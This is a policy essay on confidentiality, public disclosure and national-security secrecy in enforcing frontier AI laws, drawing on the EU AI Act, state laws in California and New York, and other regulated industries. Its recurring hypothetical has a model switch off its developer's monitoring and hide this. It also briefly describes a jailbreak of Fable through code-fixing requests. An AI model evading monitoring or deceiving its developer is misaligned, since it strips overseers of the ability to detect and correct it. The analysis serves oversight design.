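An enforcement body that defends its decisions in court will have to show judges evidence that the developer wants to keep secret. By then its files may contain incident reports, safety test results, the developer's plans for guarding its model weights, and login details for an unreleased model. Much of this needs protection, but if the law seals the whole file, outsiders can't tell whether the body dealt with an incident report or ignored it.

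### Why regulators keep secrets

A test report may reveal how a company trains its models, which could save a rival months of work. Business confidentiality, the legal protection for commercial information that a company gives to the state, exists mainly to prevent this. This protection covers less than companies tend to claim. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that under EU law information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Courts in several EU countries have rejected claims that all of a company's information is secret. A list of the public datasets used to train a model would rarely qualify, though the method for selecting the data might.

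Confidential information held by a regulator can also be stolen. A developer's security plan or a description of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and traders made more than $4 million using the unpublished company results the hackers found. An AI regulator can reduce this risk by holding fewer confidential files. For example, it can test a model on the developer's own computers instead of taking a copy of the weights.

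Regulators also want candour, and an engineer who expects to see an incident report in the newspaper will probably write a shorter one. New York's 72-hour report is compulsory, so confidentiality affects only how much the company writes. Confidentiality matters more for near misses that no law requires a company to report, because without a promise of it the company may never mention them.

### The bank whose warnings nobody could see

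American bank supervisors keep their ratings and warnings confidential, and banks may not publish them either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The Fed released the confidential letters with the review, so legislators and depositors could read the warnings only after the bank had failed.

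Publishing the warnings earlier might have made things worse, because a public warning about a bank can start a run on it. A frontier developer has no depositors, so that argument for secrecy is much weaker in AI. The Fed published the total number of open warnings across groups of banks, but those totals could not show how slowly supervisors were dealing with one bank. The American frontier AI laws rely on the same kind of aggregate reporting.

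### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI products, and anyone else involved in applying the act, which would include an outside expert who evaluates a model. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as the act's effective enforcement, particularly investigations and audits. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives the purpose as trustful cooperation between authorities. This is reasonable because an authority that expects leaks will not share much.

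Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and national authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings. They may also pass confidential material to a regulator outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with its country. If the Commission received the late report from March 2027, it could alert all 27 member states to the monitoring failure at once, but it would probably need a confidentiality arrangement with the United States before sending the file to DIGIT.

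Lawyers disagree about how far a company can use Article 78 against the regulator. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that merely claiming confidentiality is often enough to delay an authority, which then has to go to court for the right to see the material. Margoni and King argue that the article restricts what authorities pass on but doesn't cancel the developer's duty to give them information. Their reading is more convincing for frontier models, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to hand over documents.

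Gauci makes a stronger argument when he objects that the act has no procedure for settling disputes over what is secret. He proposes giving a company 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If it failed, the regulator would automatically receive the material in a secure setting.

The Court of Justice addressed a similar dispute in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, and the credit company would not explain the result, citing trade secrecy among its reasons. The Court held that the credit company had to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, so that they, not the company, could weigh the secret against her right to an explanation.

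The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it doesn't directly govern the AI Office's files. Margoni and King think its reasoning applies there too, with the company bearing the burden of proof and the authority recording its reasons. Otherwise, they warn, disclosure rules could become "self-certified opacity". They see this risk in the training data summary that developers must publish under Article 53, because the Commission's 2025 template relies on general descriptions and largely lets developers decide how much detail to give.

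This procedure checks whether a company's request for secrecy is justified, but not whether the authority's own secrecy is. The AI Office could leave a case untouched for a year and then refuse to discuss it on the grounds that it must protect the investigation. EU law lets people request Commission documents, but the courts have presumed that files in open competition cases are confidential, and they would probably treat open AI cases similarly. The act also does not require a yearly report on incidents involving general-purpose models, so the public has little information for judging the office.

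### What California and New York hide and publish

Both states exempt incident reports and developers' summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. California also exempts reports from employees, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's exemption covers what people send to DIGIT and what DIGIT forwards to other agencies. It doesn't mention DIGIT's own decisions, and the state's records law generally opens final agency decisions to the public. A journalist could therefore ask why DIGIT closed a file if she knew the file existed and DIGIT had written a decision.

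The two states also differ on sharing reports. DIGIT may send them to "other governmental entities" of any kind. California officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. New York officials might therefore never learn of an incident that a developer reported only to California. California officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing, whereas DIGIT "may consider" them.

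Each state requires a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents its office has reviewed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page, and New York's is due a year later. Each office must send its report to the governor and to the legislature or its leaders. Neither law expressly requires the office to publish the report, although California's online list has a space for a link. A more serious gap is that neither office has to disclose how many reports it passed to the attorney general or how long it took to decide.

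Anonymising reports works badly when only a handful of companies file them. If an account described AI agents breaking into another company, any reader would know which company it came from. To hide that company's identity, officials would have to remove so many details that legislators would learn almost nothing.

California's first report may be nearly empty anyway. The law sets a high threshold for reportable incidents, and campaigners want it lowered to cover the summer's hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to those that must be reported. His November plan backed wider disclosure, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but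 the public would see little of them unless the legislature also changed the confidentiality rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) let developers redact the safety documents they publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires an official to compare the two versions. An attorney general could demand the full text and sue over excessive redactions, but would first need a reason to suspect them.

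Enforcement bodies can still make their own actions visible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he was investigating the Hugging Face breach and later that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for a broader inquiry (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November the state sued OpenAI. The public could follow each step without seeing a confidential document. But announcing an investigation can harm a company that did nothing wrong, and elected officials benefit from the attention. The practice therefore suits incidents that are already public better than unproven tips.

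### Drug trials and the burden of proof

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has gone much further. It began releasing trial documents widely on request in 2010 and started publishing clinical reports on its own initiative in 2016. Companies propose redactions, but the agency decides which ones to accept.

PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The agency had agreed to remove some details, but PTC wanted the entire report kept secret. The Court of Justice ruled against the company in January 2020, although the court's own adviser had recommended a general presumption of confidentiality. The judges held that PTC had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests. On the same day, they rejected a similar claim over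 safety studies of an animal medicine.

Drug makers have patents and temporary exclusive rights over their trial data, while AI developers depend more on secrecy, so an AI regulator should probably accept more redactions about training methods. But the case for hiding a safety result is no stronger in AI than in medicine. Publication also takes staff time. The European Medicines Agency suspended most of its proactive publication in December 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and except for documents on Covid-19 products, it didn't restart until 2023.

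| Document | Who makes or proposes cuts | Main grounds | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents in California and New York | Developer | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | No official by default; the attorney general can sue |
| Yearly incident reports in both states | The state office | Much the same | No outside reviewer |
| Training-data summary in the EU | Developer | Trade secrets and confidential business information | AI Office, if it examines the summary |
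| EU clinical reports | Drug company | Commercial secrets and patients' privacy | The medicines agency, then the EU courts |

A federal AI body in the United States would start from a weaker position than the medicines agency. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that federal agencies may withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and supplied under an assurance of privacy. The company need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Congress can write a stricter test, and the FRONTIER Act would at least have the under secretary rule on disputed redactions.

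Such a test should be written before companies submit anything. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not for disclosing data the company submitted when the law already allowed disclosure.

### Investigating accidents without punishing anyone

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

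The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Crash investigation works on a similar principle. The National Transportation Safety Board finds causes and makes recommendations, but it can't fine an airline or write a rule. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hold back. Its separation from the regulator also lets the board criticise the FAA, which is partly why Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in the mid-1970s. If an enforcement body is the only investigator of an accident,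 it has little incentive to report that it ignored a warning.

Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act, now before Congress, would create something similar for AI, called the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would look for the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. It would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its findings could not make anyone civilly or criminally liable. A majority of members would have to approve each investigation under published criteria.

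The bill would put the board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. That is a poor choice because the board might have to examine the agency's own mistakes. Homeland Security previously had a Cyber Safety Review Board, which published a report in 2024 that sharply criticized Microsoft's security failures. The department dismissed that board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A statute would make the new board harder to close, but housing it elsewhere would protect it better. The new board would also probably have no reason to investigate the late-report case, because a model that evades its developer's monitoring has not necessarily attacked anyone.

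If such a board took the case, the legal protection for its evidence would need limits. The engineers might speak more freely about what they understood on 1 March if the attorney general couldn't use their interviews. But the company's logs and messages existed before the board arrived, and the attorney general should still be able to demand them. Otherwise a developer could keep damaging evidence out of court by handing it to the board first.

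### Hearing from employees

Confidential reports give a regulator only the company's account, so the regulator also needs employees who can contradict it. AP reports that the AI Office has a Whistleblower Tool for people in the industry and a separate Compliance Tool for users. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. An employer that dismisses someone who reported a breach must prove it had another reason.

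The directive also protects employees who go public after reporting a breach if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Article 78 is consistent with this, because its protection of trade secrets exempts disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but may find it hard to rely on European employment law if she loses her job.

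California's SB 53 forbids developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from retaliating against those who do. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a case can recover legal fees. The protection covers only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem may fall outside it. The act protects reports to several recipients, including the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who reports to that office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

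The RAISE Act has no such provisions, but New York's labour law protects employees who tell a public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or dangerous. They must normally try to warn their employer first, except in cases such as imminent danger. DIGIT should explain these rules on its reporting portal, because employees are unlikely to find them in the labour code.

A promise of anonymity may fail if only two people knew about the problem. Suppose an engineer tells DIGIT that managers spent ten days arguing about the disabled monitoring. If an investigator then asks for only the email thread containing that argument, the managers will quickly guess who talked. The investigator should instead request all messages about monitoring over several weeks, even though reading them takes longer.

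### A scheme with three tiers

A workable law could sort information into three tiers. Public information would appear on a fixed date unless someone justified withholding it. Shared information would go to other enforcement bodies, courts and the legislature's auditor, all under a duty of confidentiality. Restricted information would stay with named staff, preferably on the developer's own systems. Material the government has classified would follow separate rules.

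The fixed date could fall 90 days after an incident report. The developer would have the first 30 days, the limit Gauci proposes, to mark each passage it wanted withheld and explain what harm publication would cause and for how long. Unmarked passages would be published on day 90. An official from outside the enforcement body, such as a retired judge appointed by the legislature, would rule on the marked passages by day 60. That would leave the developer 30 days to ask a court to block publication. Permission to withhold a passage would expire after a year unless the official renewed it.

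The same official would review the body's own reasons for secrecy and would not accept embarrassment as one. The White House's halt to CAISSI's published assessments suggests that this power may matter as much as the power to question companies. The body could ask to delay publication to protect an open investigation, but it would have to renew the request every 90 days. The workload should be manageable. If developers filed 24 reports a year with five disputed passages each, and each passage took two hours to review, the official would need 240 hours, or about 30 working days.

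Developers would object that the scheme names a company before anyone has found a breach, and makes an honest company look worse than one that hides its incidents. The first problem is fairly easy to reduce by labelling the notice as the company's own account. The second is harder, but lower penalties for prompt, complete reports would help, and voluntary reports of near misses could go to a separate body that removes the names, as NASA does. OpenAI told CBS News that it had published its findings on the Hugging Face breach, so developers can evidently describe a serious incident in public.

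#### The late report, field by field

The developer filed its report on 11 March 2027, so the fixed date would be 9 June. New York requires the fields in the first four rows of the table. The other rows cover information that DIGIT might add or obtain later.

| Information | Tier | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Public | 1 March, published on 9 June |
| Reasons it qualifies | Public | The model deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk |
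| Short description | Public, with cuts | The model switched off monitoring and hid this |
| Whether it arose from internal use | Public | Yes |
| Developer's name and filing date | Public | The name, and 11 March |
| How the model switched off the monitoring | Restricted | Nothing until the developer fixes the flaw, then a summary |
| Logs and staff messages | Shared | Nothing, unless they become evidence in open court |
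| Engineers' names | Restricted | Nothing, unless they testify in open court |
| DIGIT's decision on referral | Public | The decision and a short reason |

The developer might ask to withhold the whole description because it reveals how the monitoring works. The outside official could agree to remove a software component's name but keep the statement that the model hid its actions. Other developers may have the same weakness, so DIGIT should warn them privately well before June, without identifying the company.

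On 9 June anyone could see that the company filed ten days after the incident. That wouldn't prove a breach, but it would prompt people to ask what happened in between. If DIGIT had decided not to involve the attorney general, its reason would be public too. Under current law, the incident only has to appear in the anonymised totals that DIGIT sends to state leaders from January 2028.

DIGIT could adopt part of this scheme without waiting for the legislature. Its power to write rules covers publication duties, so it could probably require developers to post a short public notice. The exemption from records requests doesn't appear to forbid DIGIT from publishing its own decisions with company secrets removed. DIGIT could start with the first report it receives in 2027.

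## National security: secret findings and the role of intelligence agencies

DIGIT could publish a plain account of the late report because it describes a monitoring failure. It could publish less if an incident report explained how to get a model's help with a weapon, and less still if federal officials had classified their own analysis of the incident. An enforcement body has to be able to read such material and act on it. Governments have good reasons to restrict who sees it, but the restrictions can stop the body from doing its job or leave intelligence agencies making its decisions.

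### Why a test result can need protection

Publishing a finding that a model gives good advice on biological weapons may attract people who want that advice, whereas publishing a car's failed crash test helps people avoid the car. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in their Council on Foreign Relations article that no FINRA examination of a stockbroker ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. They expect an AI testing body to produce such findings quickly.

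Only part of a test result is dangerous to publish. Suppose evaluators ask 80 people with no training in biology to plan how they would make a dangerous pathogen. Half can use the model and half can use only a search engine. Experts judge 22 of the model group's 40 plans to be workable, compared with 4 of the other group's 40. Publishing those numbers would show how serious the problem is without teaching anyone how to make a pathogen. The plans do need protection, as do the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. But if officials seal the whole file, they also hide the numbers, which are what voters, courts and other developers need most.

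If one enforcement body has access to every leading model, a spy could steal from it what they would otherwise have to steal from several companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this concern about federal systems that hold details of models. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the White House's plan for testing models limits which employees can use them and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. An enforcement body should take at least these precautions.

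Classified information and confidential business information need separate rules. A developer can waive the confidentiality that protects its business, but only the government can lift classification, which protects the state. To read classified information, a person needs a work-related reason and a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. American classification rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own test result doesn't become classified merely because it is alarming. But if a government laboratory ran the same test and classified the result, a person who disclosed it could go to prison.

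### Exemptions and sharing limits in EU law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states, as the EU treaties do, and exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Without the exemption, a civilian office could demand the documents for a missile-guidance system and learn from them how to defeat it.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model on the European market is still covered if a defence ministry also buys it, though the ministry's own system is exempt. A model built only for a defence ministry would probably be outside the act altogether. A developer could then test its riskiest ideas under a defence contract without the civilian regulator hearing about any incidents. This matters because a model can escape its operator's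 control whoever the customer is, and a military version may have fewer safeguards than the public one. Legislators can exempt military systems from the civilian body without exempting them from all supervision. Britain's defence ministry, for example, has its own nuclear safety regulator for submarine work that civilian law exempts. Such a regulator is less independent than a civilian one, but it can read classified documents.

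The security clause in Article 78 limits the information authorities may receive and pass on. Its strictest parts concern high-risk systems that police and migration authorities use, about which authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data. If a police force builds its own system, the technical documents stay on police premises and only cleared staff from the supervising authority may read them. This seems reasonable, since a leak could reveal whom the police are watching, and the supervising authority can still read the documents.

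None of this stops the Commission from demanding a frontier developer's test results. The EU treaties leave a larger gap, because they let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If a national intelligence service discovered that a popular model could help attack power grids, it would not have to tell the AI Office. The service would want to protect its source, perhaps an informant in a hacking group, but the office would only need to know which model has the weakness and roughly how to look for it.

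Even when a government shares a finding, the recipient may be unable to use it. Governments usually share classified information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without their consent. If American officials warned the Commission about a model, for example, the Commission might be unable to cite the warning in an order against the developer. It can instead treat the warning as a tip and repeat the test under Article 92, so that its order rests on a result the developer can see and challenge. This takes time, and it works only if the tip is specific enough to test.

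### The order against Mythos and Fable

The clearest example of a government using security powers in place of a safety regulator began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model, or Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

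Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government never published its own account, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped a real danger or overreacted to a minor one.

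Lutnick signed the letter, but according to Transformer the decision came after several people competed to influence the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence than they did. Bessent and Wiles later pressed his department to help reopen access. An earlier Transformer article, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, says that a report from Amazon apparently prompted the order, with no formal test or agreed threshold behind it. It adds that the administration's hostility to Anthropic made the motive hard to judge. The order relied on a national security law, but many of the people who decided how to use that law were political advisers with no obvious security expertise.

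Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos but did not mention Fable. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Anthropic still hadn't learned why the government had imposed them.

The legal basis was weak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by Mayer Brown lawyers and published on Mondaq, explains that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had said the opposite about remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The letter also relied on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. The Harvard Law Review finds it unlikely that Commerce could instead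 have listed the models as controlled goods. A company that used Fable and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, though lifting the controls may have left the court with nothing to decide.

Supporters of export controls can fairly say that the government had no other quick way to stop a dangerous model. An official can send a letter within hours, while a new statute takes years. But the process was fast because it left out almost all the checks that would have caught a mistake. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

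### Moving reviews to the National Security Agency

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several departments to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

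The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. The Commerce Department, which contains the testing centre then called CAISI, has only a consultative role in designing the scheme.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the test would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model to pass it. But the government could keep the test itself secret and still publish what it covers and how results are judged. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's audit office. Smaller developers can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

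The White House finished the voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish it, although the order classifies only the test and the threshold. An official told Axios that the White House didn't have to broadcast the scheme just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Five Democratic senators wrote to ask which agencies would make the decisions and how a developer could appeal. They requested a public answer with a classified annex if necessary (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which is a sensible format for any such scheme. The scheme was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13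 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Calling the scheme voluntary also understates the pressure on developers. A company that declines to take part knows that Commerce switched off a rival's best models for more than two weeks by sending a letter. Mondaq reports that on the day of the second letter to Anthropic, another developer initially released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The scheme therefore has some of the force of a licence, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law normally provides.

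#### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk reports that Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would carry out the reviews. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review once by another 30 days. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

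The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that an understaffed NSA would let models through untested. The case for choosing the NSA is stronger, because it has some of the government's best hackers, already holds secrets securely, and knows what foreign spies are trying to do. A new civilian office would need years to develop the same expertise and security.

The NSA's other work, however, gives it a conflict of interest. The agency reportedly knew for more than five years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it used for spying, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. In May 2017 hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An agency that reviews a model that is good at finding such flaws may want to use the model as well as make it safe. Outsiders would struggle to notice,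 because a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities. The NSA also has no special expertise in biology.

The NSA would do better as an adviser that tests for cyber capabilities and reports to a civilian body, which would make the decision and defend it. Gottheimer gave the agency a role closer to this in an earlier bill, under which the NSA would write a playbook for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Under Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, developers would report dangerous incidents first to a civilian department, Commerce, within seven days (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Commerce could share the reports with intelligence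 agencies, and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours.

#### An intelligence chief and a British comparison

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names three other leaders, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Bessent as members. The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The announcement gives it no power over individual cases. But the FTC enforces consumer law against AI companies, and its chairman now has a regular reason to discuss those companies with the head of American intelligence.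 Ferguson should record any conversation about an open case.

Britain has similar links between testing and intelligence. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director of the UK AI Security Institute, according to Transformer. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Developers still publish the vulnerabilities the institute finds, but information that GCHQ supplies is exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, whatever the public interest in it. Because the institute can't fine anyone, this secrecy affects what the public knows more than whether developers are treated fairly. If Parliament gave it enforcement powers, a developer could face a penalty based partly on evidence from GCHQ, and the institute would need the court procedures described below.

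### What European authorities could see

According to Anthropic, the UK institute tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. The June order then covered every foreign person, including officials in London and Brussels. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Mondaq's account of the two letters mentions an exception for allied governments. Anthropic said the partners that regained Mythos on 26 June were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The US government may have privately given an ally permission, but nothing public shows that any European authority could use either model between 12 and 26 June.

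Access under the voluntary scheme is no clearer. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) did not establish whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not answer. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the scheme prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

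The AI Office had no enforcement powers in June, so it could not have demanded access. It has them now. If the United States issued another order like Lutnick's, the Commission could require access to the model under Article 92 and fine the American developer for refusing, while the developer's staff could face American criminal penalties for agreeing. The United States has a reasonable concern that a secret shared with 27 countries is easier to steal. But European officials have to protect people from models on sale in Europe, and they need more information than American public statements provide.

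The two sides should settle this before the next order. American export rules already contain an exception for some exports to the agencies of cooperating governments, which a future AI rule could copy for named regulators. Those regulators could test the model on computers in the United States, with the developer's staff present, and take away only the results. The agreement should also let them use those results in their enforcement decisions. The main limit is that a president can withdraw the exception at any time. The EU might then have to bar developers from selling a model there if it can't test it.

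### What nuclear regulators learned about secrecy

In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for navy reactors. The leak could have set off a chain reaction and killed a worker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about it, but in 2004 it had agreed with the government's naval reactor office to keep the plant's documents from the public. Officials had adopted the policy to keep useful information from terrorists, but it also hid the accident from the plant's neighbours, who learned of it in 2007 through a report to Congress.

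American nuclear law also contains a better model. In 1980 Congress created a category called safeguards information, which covers details such as a plant's guard schedules and alarm layouts. It isn't classified, so people can read it without a security clearance if they show that they need it and pass a background check. A plant's engineers can therefore read about a weakness they have to fix, and a citizens' group that challenges a plant's security plan can send a vetted lawyer or expert to read the relevant parts.

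The statute includes limits meant to keep the category small. The commission must apply the minimum restrictions that safety and security require. Each quarter, it must also produce a report, available to anyone on request, that identifies what it has protected and explains why. It cannot use the law to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Even so, the commission stopped publishing its plant security inspections in 2004. Since 2006 it has published letters that indicate whether inspectors found a problem but do not describe it.

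AI law needs a similar middle category, perhaps called protected safety information. Without one, officials worried about a jailbreak must either leave its details poorly protected or classify them. Classifying them would exclude many of the engineers who could fix the flaw, since leading developers employ many foreigners and most of their staff have no clearance.

| | Business confidentiality | Protected safety information (proposed) | Classified information |
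|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A training method | Prompts that defeat a safeguard | A spy's report on a group seeking a weapon |
| Who may read it | Officials and others with a duty of confidentiality | People who need it and pass a background check | People who need it and hold a clearance |
| Who can release it | The developer, or the body after rejecting the claim | The enforcement body | The agency that classified it |

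The comparison with nuclear plants is imperfect because a guard schedule concerns one site and soon goes out of date, whereas a jailbreak may work on several companies' models for months. AI officials will therefore want to keep more information secret for longer, and will need closer supervision than the nuclear commission did.

### Other remedies and their limits

Some information will still be classified, so the body needs its own cleared staff. Perhaps five people in an office of 40 would be enough, if one of them can decide cases. Otherwise cleared advisers would have to tell an uncleared head what to do without saying why. A government can revoke the clearances it grants, and American courts largely refuse to review the merits of such decisions. Commission officials get their clearances from their home countries, so a government that dislikes an investigation could delay an official's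 clearance. The law should set a deadline for clearance decisions and require the government to give reasons for a refusal, which a cleared judge could read.

Intelligence agencies should have a duty to tell the enforcement body within 72 hours when they find a serious danger in a model on the market. They could keep the source secret but would have to disclose the danger. This duty is hard to enforce because nobody outside the agency knows what it has found. An inspector with access to the agency's files could check a sample each year.

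Whenever an agency shares a secret finding, it should also write an unclassified summary that the enforcement body can publish or give to the developer. Because the agency writes the summary itself, it can make a weak finding sound strong. An outsider with security clearance, such as the retired judge who would rule on business secrets under the three-tier scheme, should therefore check the summary against the secret finding.

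Secrecy should expire unless someone justifies renewing it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died. The government had said the plane carried secret equipment. The report, made public decades later, described serious maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. For AI, a limit of six months, renewable in writing, would suit most jailbreaks, since developers usually fix them or replace the model. The limit needs an exception for instructions on how to make a pathogen, because they stay dangerous much longer.

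A legislative committee with security clearances can read material withheld from the public and ask why a case has stalled, but it may need the government's permission to speak publicly. In 2019, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee finished a report on Russian interference, but the prime minister did not clear it for publication before that December's election, and it did not appear until July 2020. A committee overseeing AI enforcement should at least be able to announce, without permission, that it disagrees with a decision it has reviewed.

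Secret evidence is hardest to handle in court, because a company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), which concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a navy site in Oregon, a federal appeals court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could withhold the classified evidence. The EU's Court of Justice required more in *ZZ* (2013), a case about a man whom Britain had refused entry. It held that authorities must tell the person at least the essence of the grounds against him.

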